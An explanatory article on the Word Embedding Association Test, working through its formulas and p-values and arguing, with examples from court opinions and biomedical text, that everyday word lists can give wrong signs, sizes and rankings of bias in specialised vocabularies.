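# Why General-Purpose Bias Tests Can Mislead on Specialised Vocabularies

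## What an embedding bias test measures

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text (a corpus) by recording which words appear near each other. Software for search, document sorting and prediction uses the vectors in place of the words. Because people wrote the text, the vectors also reflect the associations writers make between groups of people and qualities, for instance between women's names and family life. An embedding bias test measures the strength of such an association.

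The best-known test of this kind is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017). It uses short lists of everyday words, and they checked it on general text from the web. Lawyers, doctors and financial analysts use some of those words with other meanings and refer to people differently. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, argued that the earlier methods suit court opinions poorly. WEAT is still in use, even though language models that give a word a different vector in each sentence have largely replaced fixed embeddings. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, include it in a current software package and demonstrate it on one of those newer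 models.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

An embedding is built from counts of word pairs. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which two words form a pair when they appear in the same sentence within a fixed distance of each other, called the window. An algorithm then searches for vectors whose geometry reproduces the counts, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors.

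A toy version with invented counts needs only two neighbours, "office" and "kitchen". Suppose "salary" occurs 6 times near "office" and once near "kitchen", so that its vector is (6, 1). "John" has (8, 1) and "Amy" has (3, 6). The standard way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Here u · v means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the products. The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). It ignores length, so a frequent word and a rare one can still have a cosine of 1. For "John" and "salary" the cosine is 49/49.04, or almost exactly 1. For "Amy" and "salary" it is 24/40.80, or 0.59. The two names can score differently even if neither ever appeared next to "salary", because they appeared near different other words.

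Real embeddings compress counts for a whole vocabulary into about 300 numbers per word, but group associations enter them in the same way. George and colleagues give the example of a writer who calls an engineer "he" and "handsome". If a corpus has many such sentences and few about sentimental engineers, "handsome" ends up closer to "engineer" than "sentimental" does. The link also persists in sentences without pronouns, because the engineers in them are still more likely to be men.

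Word vectors partly reflect facts about the world. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared the gender lean of occupation words in Google News vectors with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The shares explained 46% of the variation in the lean, and occupations near an even split had no measurable lean. But people's ratings of each occupation as stereotypically male or female predicted the lean better than the shares did, and when both were in one regression, only the ratings still mattered. So an association in an embedding can reflect who does a job, what people think about who does it, or both, and we can't tell which from the cosine alone.

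### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT is modelled on a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the IAT, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can, with two categories sharing one response. In one round, flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones; in another, the pairings are swapped. Most people are faster in the first round, and the difference in response times is the measure of association. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, researchers have used the test to show that most Americans have an implicit preference for white over black faces and for young over old people. In WEAT, Caliskan and colleagues replaced response time with cosine similarity.

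The test needs four lists of words. In a test for social bias, lists X and Y contain group words, which stand for groups of people, such as given names, surnames and pronouns. Lists A and B contain quality words, which stand for the qualities the groups are compared on, such as pleasant and unpleasant.

Most papers instead use the terms "target" and "attribute" words, but they differ on which is which. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) treat the groups as targets. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, treat words like "he" and "she" as attributes and the career or science words as targets. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use "demographic attributes" where Caliskan and colleagues have targets. Caliskan and colleagues do both, with names as targets in some tests and gender terms as attributes in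 others.

Swapping the X and Y word lists with the A and B lists leaves the numerator of the score below unchanged, because it adds and subtracts the same four average cosines in a different order. The denominator changes because it measures spread over the words in X and Y. The swap therefore preserves the direction of the result but may change its size and p-value.

The calculation starts with one word at a time. The association of a group word w with the two lists of quality words is

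s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value means that w lies closer to the A words than to the B words. The effect size then compares the two groups:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

If X contains the names of one group, Y the names of another, A pleasant words and B unpleasant words, a positive d means that the first group's names are more strongly associated with pleasant words, relative to unpleasant words, than the second group's are. A negative d means the reverse. The order of the lists is arbitrary, and swapping X and Y turns 1.2 into −1.2, so readers can interpret the sign of a reported d only if they know the order used.

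In this example, each group has two invented names. The first group's names have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the second group's have −0.02 and 0.02. The group averages are 0.08 and 0.00, a difference of 0.08. The four values have a mean of 0.04 and a population standard deviation of 0.045, so d is about 1.79. Its maximum is 2, which occurs when all the words within each group have the same association and the two groups differ. The population standard deviation divides by the number of words, while the sample version divides by one less and gives a d of 1.55. The published formula has only "std-dev", and the choice of version noticeably changes d with lists this short.

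The effect size, d, measures how cleanly the two groups separate relative to the scatter among the words. It is purely comparative, so lowering all four associations by 0.50 leaves d at 1.79, even though every name then lies much closer to the unpleasant words. Dividing all four by ten shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.08 to 0.008 but again leaves d at 1.79, so a tiny but consistent gap can score as high as a wide one.

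WEAT uses a permutation test to judge whether the separation might be due to chance. The test pools the group words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and calculates how often a split gives a larger difference than the real one, where the difference is the sum of s over X minus the sum of s over Y. Four names can be split in six ways. The real split gives 0.16, and the others give 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. The formula in the original paper counts only strictly larger values, so p is 0. The paper's description in words also counts ties, which include the real split itself. By that definition p is 1/6, which is far from significant, so an effect size near the maximum can rest on almost no evidence.

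Longer lists help because they allow more splits. Eight names a side allow 12,870, and thirty-two a side allow more than 10¹⁸, so programs draw a random sample; Chaloner and Maldonado cap theirs at 100,000. George and colleagues instead read the p-value as a second measure of the stereotype itself, where 0 means perfect separation in the expected direction, 0.5 means none, and 1 means perfect separation in the opposite direction. On either reading, the sample consists of words. Caliskan and colleagues stress that their "subjects" are not people, and that their effect sizes and p-values do not have the same meaning as those of the IAT.

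### What stands behind the test

The case for WEAT rests mainly on its agreement with the IAT. Caliskan and colleagues chose IAT studies of general social attitudes, leaving out those of particular subpopulations, and reused their word lists. They took ready-made vectors that the GloVe algorithm had produced, using a 10-word window, from Common Crawl, an 840-billion-word scrape of the web. They began with uncontroversial comparisons, in which flowers should come out as more pleasant than insects, and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons. These serve as controls because the answer is known beforehand, so a wrong result would mean something is wrong with the test. Both came out as expected, and so did the socially charged comparisons.

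| First pair of lists | Second pair of lists | d in the IAT | d in WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
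| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Two further tests used names from a field experiment on hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names and found that those with European American names got more interview offers. In WEAT, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with a d of 1.50 on one set of quality words and 1.28 on another. In a single-word variant of the method, the female association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations.

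All eight comparisons in the table have the right direction, which strongly supports reading the sign of d on this kind of text. But the correlation between the two columns' rankings by effect size is close to zero (−0.02). The comparison of male and female names on career and family, for example, has the smallest effect in the IAT column and the largest in the WEAT column. Eight comparisons are few, the IAT studies differed in format and number of participants, and Caliskan and colleagues never presented the effect sizes in the two columns as comparable. Still, the original validation doesn't support concluding that one bias is larger than another because its d is larger.

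The word lists matter as much as the formula. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) printed them in a draft of the same paper. The main pleasant and unpleasant lists have 25 words each. The pleasant words include "love", "health" and "freedom", and the unpleasant ones include "divorce", "jail", "assault" and "prison". These are safe choices for newspapers and web pages, because most readers would sort them the same way. But in a family court "divorce" is a type of case, and in a criminal court "assault" is a charge.

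In the draft, Caliskan and colleagues also predict that other corpora and algorithms would give similar results. To check this, they reran every test on vectors that another algorithm, word2vec, had learned from Google News, and again found large and statistically significant effects throughout. The results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of GloVe or of one web scrape. The check tells us little about text from a single profession, however, since news and web pages are both written for general readers.

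### Specialised vocabularies

A specialised vocabulary is the language of a field in which familiar words have lost or changed their everyday meaning or tone. In tennis reports, for example, "love", usually a very positive word, means a score of zero, and a "bagel" is a set that one player lost without winning a game. Such language causes trouble for sentiment dictionaries, which are lists of positive and negative words that analysts count to rate the tone of a text. Rice and Zorn (2019), in *Corpus-based dictionaries for sentiment analysis of specialized vocabularies*, argue that methods based on these dictionaries have serious validity problems when applied to specialised vocabularies. WEAT's lists of pleasant and unpleasant words are, in effect, two very short sentiment dictionaries.

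Rare or missing words cause less trouble than common words with a specialised meaning. If a quality word never occurs in the corpus, it has no vector, and a careful analyst will notice the gap. But "love" occurs often in tennis reports, so it gets a good vector, which reflects the word's use as a score. The formula still returns a number between −2 and 2, which looks just like a result from general text.

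A specialised vocabulary may change a word's meaning or only its valence (whether it expresses something good or bad). "Bagel" changes its meaning altogether. "Assault" means roughly the same in a criminal judgment as it does elsewhere, but there it appears as a matter of record, beside the names of defendants, victims, officers and judges alike. A test that treats nearness to "assault" as a sign of unfavourable treatment may be measuring only involvement in a certain kind of case.

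### Wrong sign, wrong size, wrong ranking

Word lists that don't fit the text can damage a bias test's result in several ways, and these lead to different bad decisions.

The worst error is a wrong sign, where the test identifies the favoured group as the disfavoured one. Suppose an analyst of tennis reports uses "love" and "joy" as the pleasant words, although "love" in tennis means a score of zero. The names of players who often lose have a cosine of 0.30 with "love" and 0.05 with "joy", while champions' names have 0.10 and 0.15. The averages are 0.175 for the losers and 0.125 for the champions, so if both groups are equally close to the unpleasant words, the losers appear to be the favoured group. Yet the champions are closer to "joy", the only pleasant word that kept its everyday tone. Anyone who then adjusts the vectors to equalise the two groups will move them in the wrong direction.

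The choice of group words can also flip the sign of a score, even in everyday language. In an example from *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019), "door" is more male than "curtain" when "masculine" and "feminine" represent the genders, but more female than "curtain" when "man" and "woman" do. The example is deliberately extreme because each of the lists being compared contains only one word. Unless the two words tie exactly, d can only be 2 or −2, so even the slightest difference produces a score of the maximum size. Longer lists reduce the effect of any one odd word, but they don't help when a whole field uses many of the words in the same unusual way.

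An error in the size of the effect is harder to spot, because the direction looks sensible. Quality words that have become neutral in a field add noise. In the worked example above, such words might change the associations from 0.10, 0.06, −0.02 and 0.02 to 0.07, 0.00, 0.03 and −0.02. The first group still scores higher on average, but d drops from 1.79 to 0.88, and a reader would mistake a strong association for a much weaker one. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because d can be close to 2 when the actual gap between groups is tiny. These errors matter most to people who have set a threshold for acceptable bias, or who want to know how much bias a change to the model has removed.

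A test can also rank groups or corpora in the wrong order. A hospital may want to know which of several groups its records describe least favourably, or a developer may need to choose between two training corpora. Even if the sign of every individual result is right, the ranking can be wrong when the word lists fit one group or corpus better than another. Chaloner and Maldonado ran the same five gender tests on embeddings from news, Twitter, biomedical papers and a gender-balanced selection from Wikipedia, and concluded that some domains are more prone to gender bias than others. That conclusion depends on the listed words representing the intended concepts equally well in all four corpora. A list that suits news but not biomedical papers can make the papers look less biased than they are.

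Bias rankings of embeddings are unreliable even without a specialised vocabulary. *Fair Embedding Engine* (2020) describes an earlier toolkit, WEFE, that ranked ready-made embeddings using WEAT and other bias measures. The measures largely agreed for gender but only weakly for race and religion, so which embedding ranked as more biased depended partly on the measure chosen.

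## Running the standard test on court opinions

The argument that bias tests should fit their field comes from Matthews and colleagues at Thomson Reuters Labs, part of a company that sells legal research software. Such software uses embeddings to classify opinions and to extract the outcomes of motions, which are parties' requests to the court, for example to dismiss the case. The researchers were concerned that software built on biased vectors might misreport who wins, and that developers who had screened the vectors with a general-purpose test would think they had dealt with the problem.

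Matthews and colleagues trained word2vec vectors, with 300 numbers per word and a 10-word window, on more than 12 million US opinions. The opinions come from 1,949 federal, state and territorial jurisdictions, some of which no longer exist, and the oldest date from 1650. Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019) had found racial bias in embeddings of appellate opinions, using about a tenth as many opinions. Before training, Matthews and colleagues joined common phrases into single units, so that "State of Washington" would not count as a mention of a person called Washington. They then ran WEAT on the vectors with the original word lists from Caliskan and colleagues and with new lists for legal text.

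### The original lists

The table sets their results with the original lists beside those that Caliskan and colleagues got from web text.

| First pair of lists | Second pair of lists | d, web text | d, court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.88 |
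| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81 | 1.75 |

All four effects keep their direction. Both controls pass comfortably on the paper's scale, where 0.5 is a medium effect. The two social comparisons show bias: European American names are closer to pleasant words than African American names are, and men's names are closer to career words than women's are. The general-purpose test therefore does detect associations in legal text, whatever its problems there.

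Jinturkar (2023), in *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions*, got the same result for race from separately trained GloVe vectors, using over 6 million federal and state cases from 1860 to 2009. In nearly all regions and periods, traditionally Black names were closer to unpleasant words and traditionally White names closer to pleasant ones. The study used only everyday words, so it supports the claim that such words can reveal racial bias in opinions, but it does not show what legal words would have added.

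The scores for flowers and for African American names both fell by 0.53, but the change of algorithm may explain part of the drop, because Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe on web text and Matthews and colleagues used word2vec on opinions. The score for instruments and weapons, another test with everyday words, rose slightly. For both reasons, the smaller effects in the table don't establish that everyday words work less well in court opinions.

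The control may pass in court opinions because many of them are about crime. Words for guns and knives appear in criminal cases near words from the unpleasant list, such as "assault" and "jail", so the control can pass even if some of the pleasant words have lost their everyday tone.

The test on careers and families works on court opinions almost unchanged, because "salary", "parents" and "wedding" mean much the same to a judge as to anyone else.

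### Men, women and motions

Matthews and colleagues also compared men and women on pleasantness. Caliskan and colleagues did not make this comparison, so there is no original result to compare with theirs. The closest result is in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), which reports no clear difference in positive and negative sentiment between men's and women's names in general-purpose vectors.

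They represented the groups with three sets of words: Caliskan's given names (eight per group), given names from a database of judges (76 per group) and gender terms such as "he", "she" and "woman" (ten per group). They compared the groups in each set on the everyday pleasant and unpleasant words and on two pairs of legal lists. The first pair was meant to capture tone in legal writing, with words like "honorable" and "courteous" in one list and words like "erroneous" and "baseless" in the other. They built these long lists by expanding a few seed words with Rice and Zorn's method. They wrote the second pair by hand to capture outcomes, with verbs like "granted" and "affirmed" in one list and verbs like "denied" and "overruled" in the other.

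Male words come first in every comparison, so a positive d indicates bias in favour of men and a negative d indicates bias in favour of women. The figures in brackets are errors the authors calculated by resampling the word lists.

| Group words | Pleasant, unpleasant | Positive, negative legal words | Granted, denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan's names | 0.208 (0.013) | −0.198 (0.003) | 0.506 (0.009) |
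| Judges' names | −0.495 (0.008) | −0.254 (0.003) | 0.603 (0.007) |
| Gender terms | −0.197 (0.009) | 0.089 (0.007) | 0.457 (0.008) |

The scores for motions are all positive and near the medium mark. Whichever words represent men and women, the male words are closer than the female words to those about winning a motion.

The scores for tone don't agree in this way. With judges' names, women come out ahead on both the everyday pleasantness words and the legal words. With gender terms, women are slightly ahead on the everyday words, while men are barely ahead on the legal words. With Caliskan's names, men are slightly ahead on the everyday words and women are slightly ahead on the legal words.

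Matthews and colleagues sum up the pleasantness results as a bias in favour of women, and conclude that positive sentiment does not necessarily go with a positive outcome. That summary holds for judges' names and gender terms but not for Caliskan's names. The exception matters because an analyst who used ready-made lists for both the groups and the qualities would have paired Caliskan's names with the pleasantness words, and found a bias of 0.208 in favour of men, the same sign as the result for motions. For these names, the legal list for tone, not the everyday one, gives a result with the opposite sign to the outcomes.

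It is hard to tell how reliable these signs are, because the tables give no p-values from the permutation test and the bracketed errors can't take their place. At no more than 0.013, the errors are too small to describe how much d would change with a different choice of words. They probably describe the precision of an average over many resamples, which would fit the charts in the same paper, where the axis is labelled "mean effect size". An error of that type shrinks as the computer draws more resamples, however short the word lists are. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses the same technique more informatively by resampling the words 1,000 times for each year and keeping the whole distribution of scores.

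A rough calculation can stand in for the missing p-values. Shuffling the names between the two groups doesn't alter the denominator of d, because the denominator covers all the names together. The spread of the shuffled scores therefore depends only on the number of words. For n words a side, their standard deviation is

2 / √(2n − 1)

when d uses the population standard deviation. This gives 0.52 for Caliskan's eight names a side, 0.46 for the ten gender terms and 0.16 for the 76 judges' names. All six scores from the two short lists lie within about one standard deviation of zero, and shuffling alone would produce scores as large as the biggest of them about a third of the time. For judges' names, the score on positive legal words (−0.254) is 1.6 standard deviations from zero, which is still unconvincing. The scores on pleasantness (−0.495) and on motions (0.603) are 3.0 and 3.7 away.

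So most of the changes of sign in the gender table could be noise. The exception is the contrast among judges' names, where women's names are closer to pleasant words and men's are closer to "granted". The three positive scores for motions also support one another to some extent, though they all come from the same set of vectors and the same pair of outcome lists.

Reporting p-values for an adapted test takes little effort. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adapts WEAT to job adverts, using 20 in assertive language and 20 in communal language. It reports a p-value from 2,000 permutations with each effect size.

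### Surnames

Because opinions usually give a person's full name once and then only the surname, Matthews and colleagues used surnames to test for racial bias. They chose surnames from the 2010 US census that had a more than 90% probability of indicating a given race. They compared European surnames with those of four other groups, with up to 200 names in each list. The African American list has 164 names. The Native American list has only 46 because the company's collection has few tribal court opinions.

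They published these results as a bar chart without numbers, so only their descriptions of the sizes are available. Hispanic surnames score slightly worse than European ones on everyday pleasantness and much worse on both pairs of legal lists. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames are much closer to pleasant words than European surnames are, but they have a large disadvantage on the legal words for tone. The evidence on motions is weaker for this group, because when the authors retrained the vectors on opinions from different periods, they found a moderate disadvantage in only some of the periods. African American surnames had a moderate to large disadvantage on both pairs of legal lists in every period.

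These results are statistically more robust than those for gender. With 200 names on each side, shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only 0.10, so effects that the authors call large must lie many standard deviations from zero. Chance in the choice of names can't plausibly explain why Asian and Pacific Islander surnames move from one side to the other.

Word frequency might still contribute to the results, separately from bias. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) reports that on US Twitter, WEAT scores against Black names correlated with other measures of prejudice in the same metropolitan areas, but that the link came from how often the names occur. Embeddings tend to confuse frequency with positivity, and Black names are rarer on Twitter where few Black Americans live, so the names looked more negative there only because they were rarer. Matthews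 and colleagues required surnames in most groups to appear in at least 300 opinions, but this minimum doesn't make the groups equally common. Frequency might even help to produce a reversal, if the favourable words are more common than the unfavourable ones in one pair of lists and rarer in the other.

Taken at face value, the surname results show each kind of error. An analyst who used only the everyday words would get the sign wrong for the tone of legal writing around Asian and Pacific Islander names, and would badly underestimate the disadvantage for Hispanic names. The ranking would also be wrong, because the everyday words rank Asian and Pacific Islander names first, European names second and Hispanic names slightly behind, while the legal words for tone rank European names first and both other groups far behind. Anyone who used the everyday scores to decide which groups to investigate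 would therefore leave Asian and Pacific Islander names until last.

The gender table contains a similar reversal. Of the three pairs of group lists, judges' names give the most favourable result for women on pleasantness and the least favourable on motions. But the differences between the three scores for motions are small and may mean nothing.

### Whether the results conflict

A critic can accept these numbers and still deny that the everyday test got anything wrong, because being described pleasantly is different from winning in court. A judge may write about a widow with sympathy and dismiss her claim, or write about a fraudster with contempt and grant his motion to exclude evidence. If women's names lie closer to pleasant words in opinions and men's names lie closer to "granted", both findings can describe the same text accurately.

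Social psychology gives the critic some support. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) starts from the Stereotype Content Model, in which people judge groups separately on warmth (their perceived intentions and trustworthiness) and competence (their perceived ability). Under the model, a marginalised group often rates high on one and low on the other. A single scale from pleasant to unpleasant can't represent that mixture, so nobody should expect it to agree with a scale that measures something else.

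The error lies in treating a result about pleasantness as evidence of how a legal tool will perform. Matthews and colleagues describe a tool that extracts the outcomes of motions and undercounts the successful ones in a jurisdiction with a diverse population. Lawyers there see a low success rate and advise clients to settle when they might have won. If the developers had first screened the vectors using Hispanic surnames and the standard test's everyday words, they would have found a slight disadvantage for those surnames and might well have released the tool. The test would have measured pleasantness correctly but given them no basis for a conclusion about the tool.

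This reply is sound, but it defends a weaker claim than the one about specialised vocabularies. Pleasantness would be poor evidence of success in ordinary English too. Football reports might describe a team affectionately even though it loses most of its matches, without any word changing its meaning. The contrast between "pleasant" and "granted" therefore shows that developers should measure the quality that matters to their system, not that legal usage has changed what "pleasant" means.

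The legal lists for tone are the fairer test of the claim about vocabulary, because Matthews and colleagues built them to capture the same thing as the everyday lists, but in the language of judges. For gender, the legal and everyday lists give scores of opposite sign with Caliskan's names and with gender terms, but all four scores are small enough to be noise. With judges' names, the signs match. That leaves the Asian and Pacific Islander surnames as the main evidence, and even there the legal lists may have measured a different quality, since "courteous" describes a person, whereas "erroneous" usually describes an argument or a ruling.

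Running the legal lists on web text would help to separate the two explanations, but Matthews and colleagues don't report doing this. If Asian and Pacific Islander surnames also scored badly there, the legal lists would be measuring something other than pleasantness in any kind of text. If the surnames scored well on web text with both kinds of list, and badly only in opinions with the legal lists, that would be good evidence that the field's vocabulary makes the difference.

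### Later tests in law

Much of the other work on bias in legal text addresses related questions. *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it* covers embeddings of legal documents from several countries and a method for neutralising their gender bias. *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models* (2024) covers models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) uses a long list of descriptions of people to examine a collection of court decisions.

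Ratovicius and Tommasel, in *Distilling Multilingual Models for Few-Shot Gender-Bias Detection in Spanish Judicial Texts*, reviewed 65 studies and concluded that adapting models to the legal domain makes implicit bias easier to detect. The figures they cite for adaptation are mostly accuracy scores. For instance, models trained on legal text beat general ones by 5 to 10 points at classifying legal documents. This gain makes it plausible that legal language needs special treatment, but it doesn't show that adapted models are better at testing for bias. Ratovicius and Tommasel also found that studies measure fairness in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

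A study of Indian divorce proceedings tests the argument more closely. In *Disentangling Societal Inequality from Model Biases*, Dutta, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) collected 17,306 proceedings from 2012 to 2021 and replaced every mention of the parties with "husband" or "wife". To find out which of the two the records link to mistreatment, they picked ten unpleasant verbs that are frequent in the proceedings, including "beat", "threaten" and "torture". They left the list of pleasant verbs empty because verbs such as "love" and "care" were too rare to have reliable vectors.

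The resulting WEAT score was close to zero, which would normally indicate that the records treat husbands and wives alike. But "the husband tortured the wife" and "the wife tortured the husband" contain the same words at the same distances, so both spouses end up equally close to "tortured". Dutta and colleagues therefore used a program that identifies the subject and object of each sentence, and replaced the spouses with four invented words, for male perpetrator, female perpetrator, male victim and female victim. They retrained the vectors ten times and averaged the scores. After this change, the word for female victims was closer to the unpleasant verbs than the word for male victims, and the word for male perpetrators was closer than the word for female perpetrators.

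Unlike Matthews and colleagues, they also checked the result with a second method. They had a language model judge whether each sentence supported a statement such as "A man tortures a woman" or its reverse. The model treated the sexes unequally, so they first retrained it on examples chosen to expose this, which cut its bias score from 0.27 to 0.10 on a scale that runs to 2. For nine of the ten verbs, men were the perpetrators more often than women. The shares of sentences supporting the two versions differed by an average of 0.41 for verbs of physical violence, such as "beat" and "slap", and 0.19 for the others. A manual check of 200 random sentence-statement pairs agreed with the overall pattern. The sentences record allegations, and the method ignores a denial in the next sentence, so these figures describe the content of the records and not what happened in the marriages.

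The near-zero score was therefore a false negative. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) makes the general point that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but can't prove that none does. The Indian study strengthens the case that a test that works on general text can fail on court records. It doesn't support choosing better words as a remedy, because Dutta and colleagues had already chosen their verbs from the divorce proceedings, and the test still failed until they distinguished the vectors by role.

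The same problem may affect the lists of granted and denied motions. In "the court granted Smith's motion against Jones", the winner and the loser both appear near "granted", and the judge's name may be nearby too. Opinions often give judges' full names, and women make up only 12.3% of historical appointments to the federal bench, so many of the men's given names near "granted" may belong to judges. A d of 0.603 for judges' names could result either from men winning more motions in the corpus or from men ruling on more of them.

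## Reading the result: direction, significance and missing words

Readers can misinterpret a correctly calculated WEAT score if they misread its sign or p-value, or don't know which words went into it. All of these problems affect Chaloner and Maldonado's comparison of corpora, which later authors have cited as showing that biomedical text is less biased than news.

They used ready-made word2vec vectors trained on Google News, 400 million Twitter posts and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For PubMed they had two sets, trained with windows of 2 and 30 words. They also used the FastText algorithm to train their own vectors on GAP, a small collection of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns.

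Each of the five tests compared two lists of quality words by their closeness to 11 male terms, such as "he" and "father", and 11 female terms. A positive d means the first list leans more towards the male terms than the second. This is the stereotypical direction in every row. The figures in brackets are one-sided p-values.

| Lists compared | Google News | Twitter | PubMed, window 2 | PubMed, window 30 | GAP |
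|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, family | 1.37 (0.0012) | 1.31 (0.0029) | −0.42 (0.7947) | 0.67 (0.0962) | 1.44 (0.0015) |
| Maths, arts | 1.02 (0.0173) | 0.65 (0.1035) | −1.40 (0.9996) | −1.20 (0.9966) | 1.04 (0.0957) |
| Science, arts | 1.25 (0.0044) | 0.74 (0.0715) | −0.98 (0.9797) | −0.37 (0.7670) | 0.71 (0.1434) |
| Intelligence, appearance | 0.98 (0.0001) | 0.37 (0.1003) | 0.18 (0.2653) | 0.36 (0.0848) | −0.64 (0.9988) |
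| Strength, weakness | 0.89 (0.0059) | 0.20 (0.2971) | 0.48 (0.0968) | 0.72 (0.0237) | 0.77 (0.0018) |

Chaloner and Maldonado counted a p-value below 0.05 as significant bias. By that rule, Google News is biased on all five tests, while PubMed is biased on one test with the wide window and on none with the narrow one. They concluded that PubMed showed the least gender bias, as they had expected of scientific text.

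### A strong association with a p-value near 1

The maths and arts row doesn't fit that conclusion. PubMed's score of −1.40 is the second-largest of the 25 ignoring sign, yet it is the least significant, with a p-value of 0.9996.

WEAT's p-value is the share of random splits that give a larger difference than the real one. It is one-sided, so it is small only when the real difference is unusually high. When the real difference is unusually low, almost every random split gives a larger one, and p approaches 1. In the earlier example with four names, swapping the two groups turns a difference of 0.16 into −0.16. The other five splits then all give larger differences, so p rises from 0 to 5/6, although the vectors have not changed.

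A two-sided test counts the splits whose result is at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. When the two lists are equally long, every split has a mirror image with the opposite sign, so the two-sided p-value is twice the smaller tail probability. For maths and arts in PubMed, this gives 2 × (1 − 0.9996) = 0.0008 with the narrow window and 0.007 with the wide one. For Google News, it gives 0.035. The evidence for a reversed association in PubMed is therefore stronger than that for the stereotypical association in Google News.

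The reversal for science and arts is less secure. Its two-sided p-value is 0.47 with the wide window and 0.04 with the narrow one, which would not be significant after correcting for running 25 tests. It also isn't independent of the maths result, because both tests use the same eight arts words.

A one-sided test is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether a corpus contains a particular stereotype. PubMed shows no sign of linking maths with men, and the one-sided result reflects that correctly. But Chaloner and Maldonado define gender bias as an inclination towards or prejudice against one gender, and their null hypothesis is that the two lists don't differ. By that definition, a strong reversed association is also a bias.

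They also misdescribe the p-value, which makes the mistake easier to miss. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that the hypothesis is true. They describe it as that probability, and add that "the higher this p-value is the less bias there is". On that reading, 0.9996 would make it almost certain that maths and arts words lean the same way. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) repeat the description in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, which covers 304 papers.

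A middling p-value doesn't show that bias is absent either, partly because the biases of words in the same list can cancel out. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* proves that d can be exactly zero when each list contains one word that leans male and another that leans equally female.

### Why maths might have changed sides

The reversal also appears in other sets of vectors. Rios, Joshi and Shin (2020), in *Quantifying 60 Years of Gender Bias in Biomedical Research with Word Embeddings*, trained separate vectors on the PubMed titles and abstracts of each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s and ran the same five tests. The score for maths and arts was negative in every decade. They took this to mean that female words are closer to maths than male words are, but a negative d shows only that maths words lean less towards the male terms than arts words do, and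 both lists could still lean male or both lean female.

The listed words' other uses in biomedical prose may explain the result. A "novel" mutation is a new one, "the literature" means earlier studies, and "addition" often belongs to the phrase "in addition". "Calculus" can mean a kidney stone or the tartar on teeth. If these uses dominate, the test isn't comparing mathematics with the arts.

This hypothesis is untested. Changed meanings could push d either way, so they would explain a meaningless score more easily than a consistently negative one. For example, kidney stones are more common in men, so that sense of "calculus" would probably raise d. The arts words are also unlikely to be the whole cause, because Rios and colleagues found no reversal in the science and arts test, which uses the same arts list.

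The reversal could also come from the papers' topics. PubMed includes psychology, and articles on why fewer women study mathematics would put "math" near "women" and "girls". An analyst could narrow down the explanations by printing the association of each of the 16 words, reading a sample of sentences containing the words that contribute most, and rerunning the test without the words that have a different biomedical use. Chaloner and Maldonado published their code and data, so this would take little work.

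### Windows, hashtags and missing words

The two PubMed columns show how much a training setting can matter. Widening the window from 2 words to 30 raised all five scores. The career and family score went from −0.42 to 0.67, and the strength and weakness result became statistically significant. Narrow windows tend to capture words with similar grammatical roles, while wide ones tend to capture words on the same topic. Chaloner and Maldonado took the smaller p-values to mean that bias was greater with the wide window on every test, but the two reversed associations weakened, from −1.40 to −1.20 and from −0.98 to −0.37.

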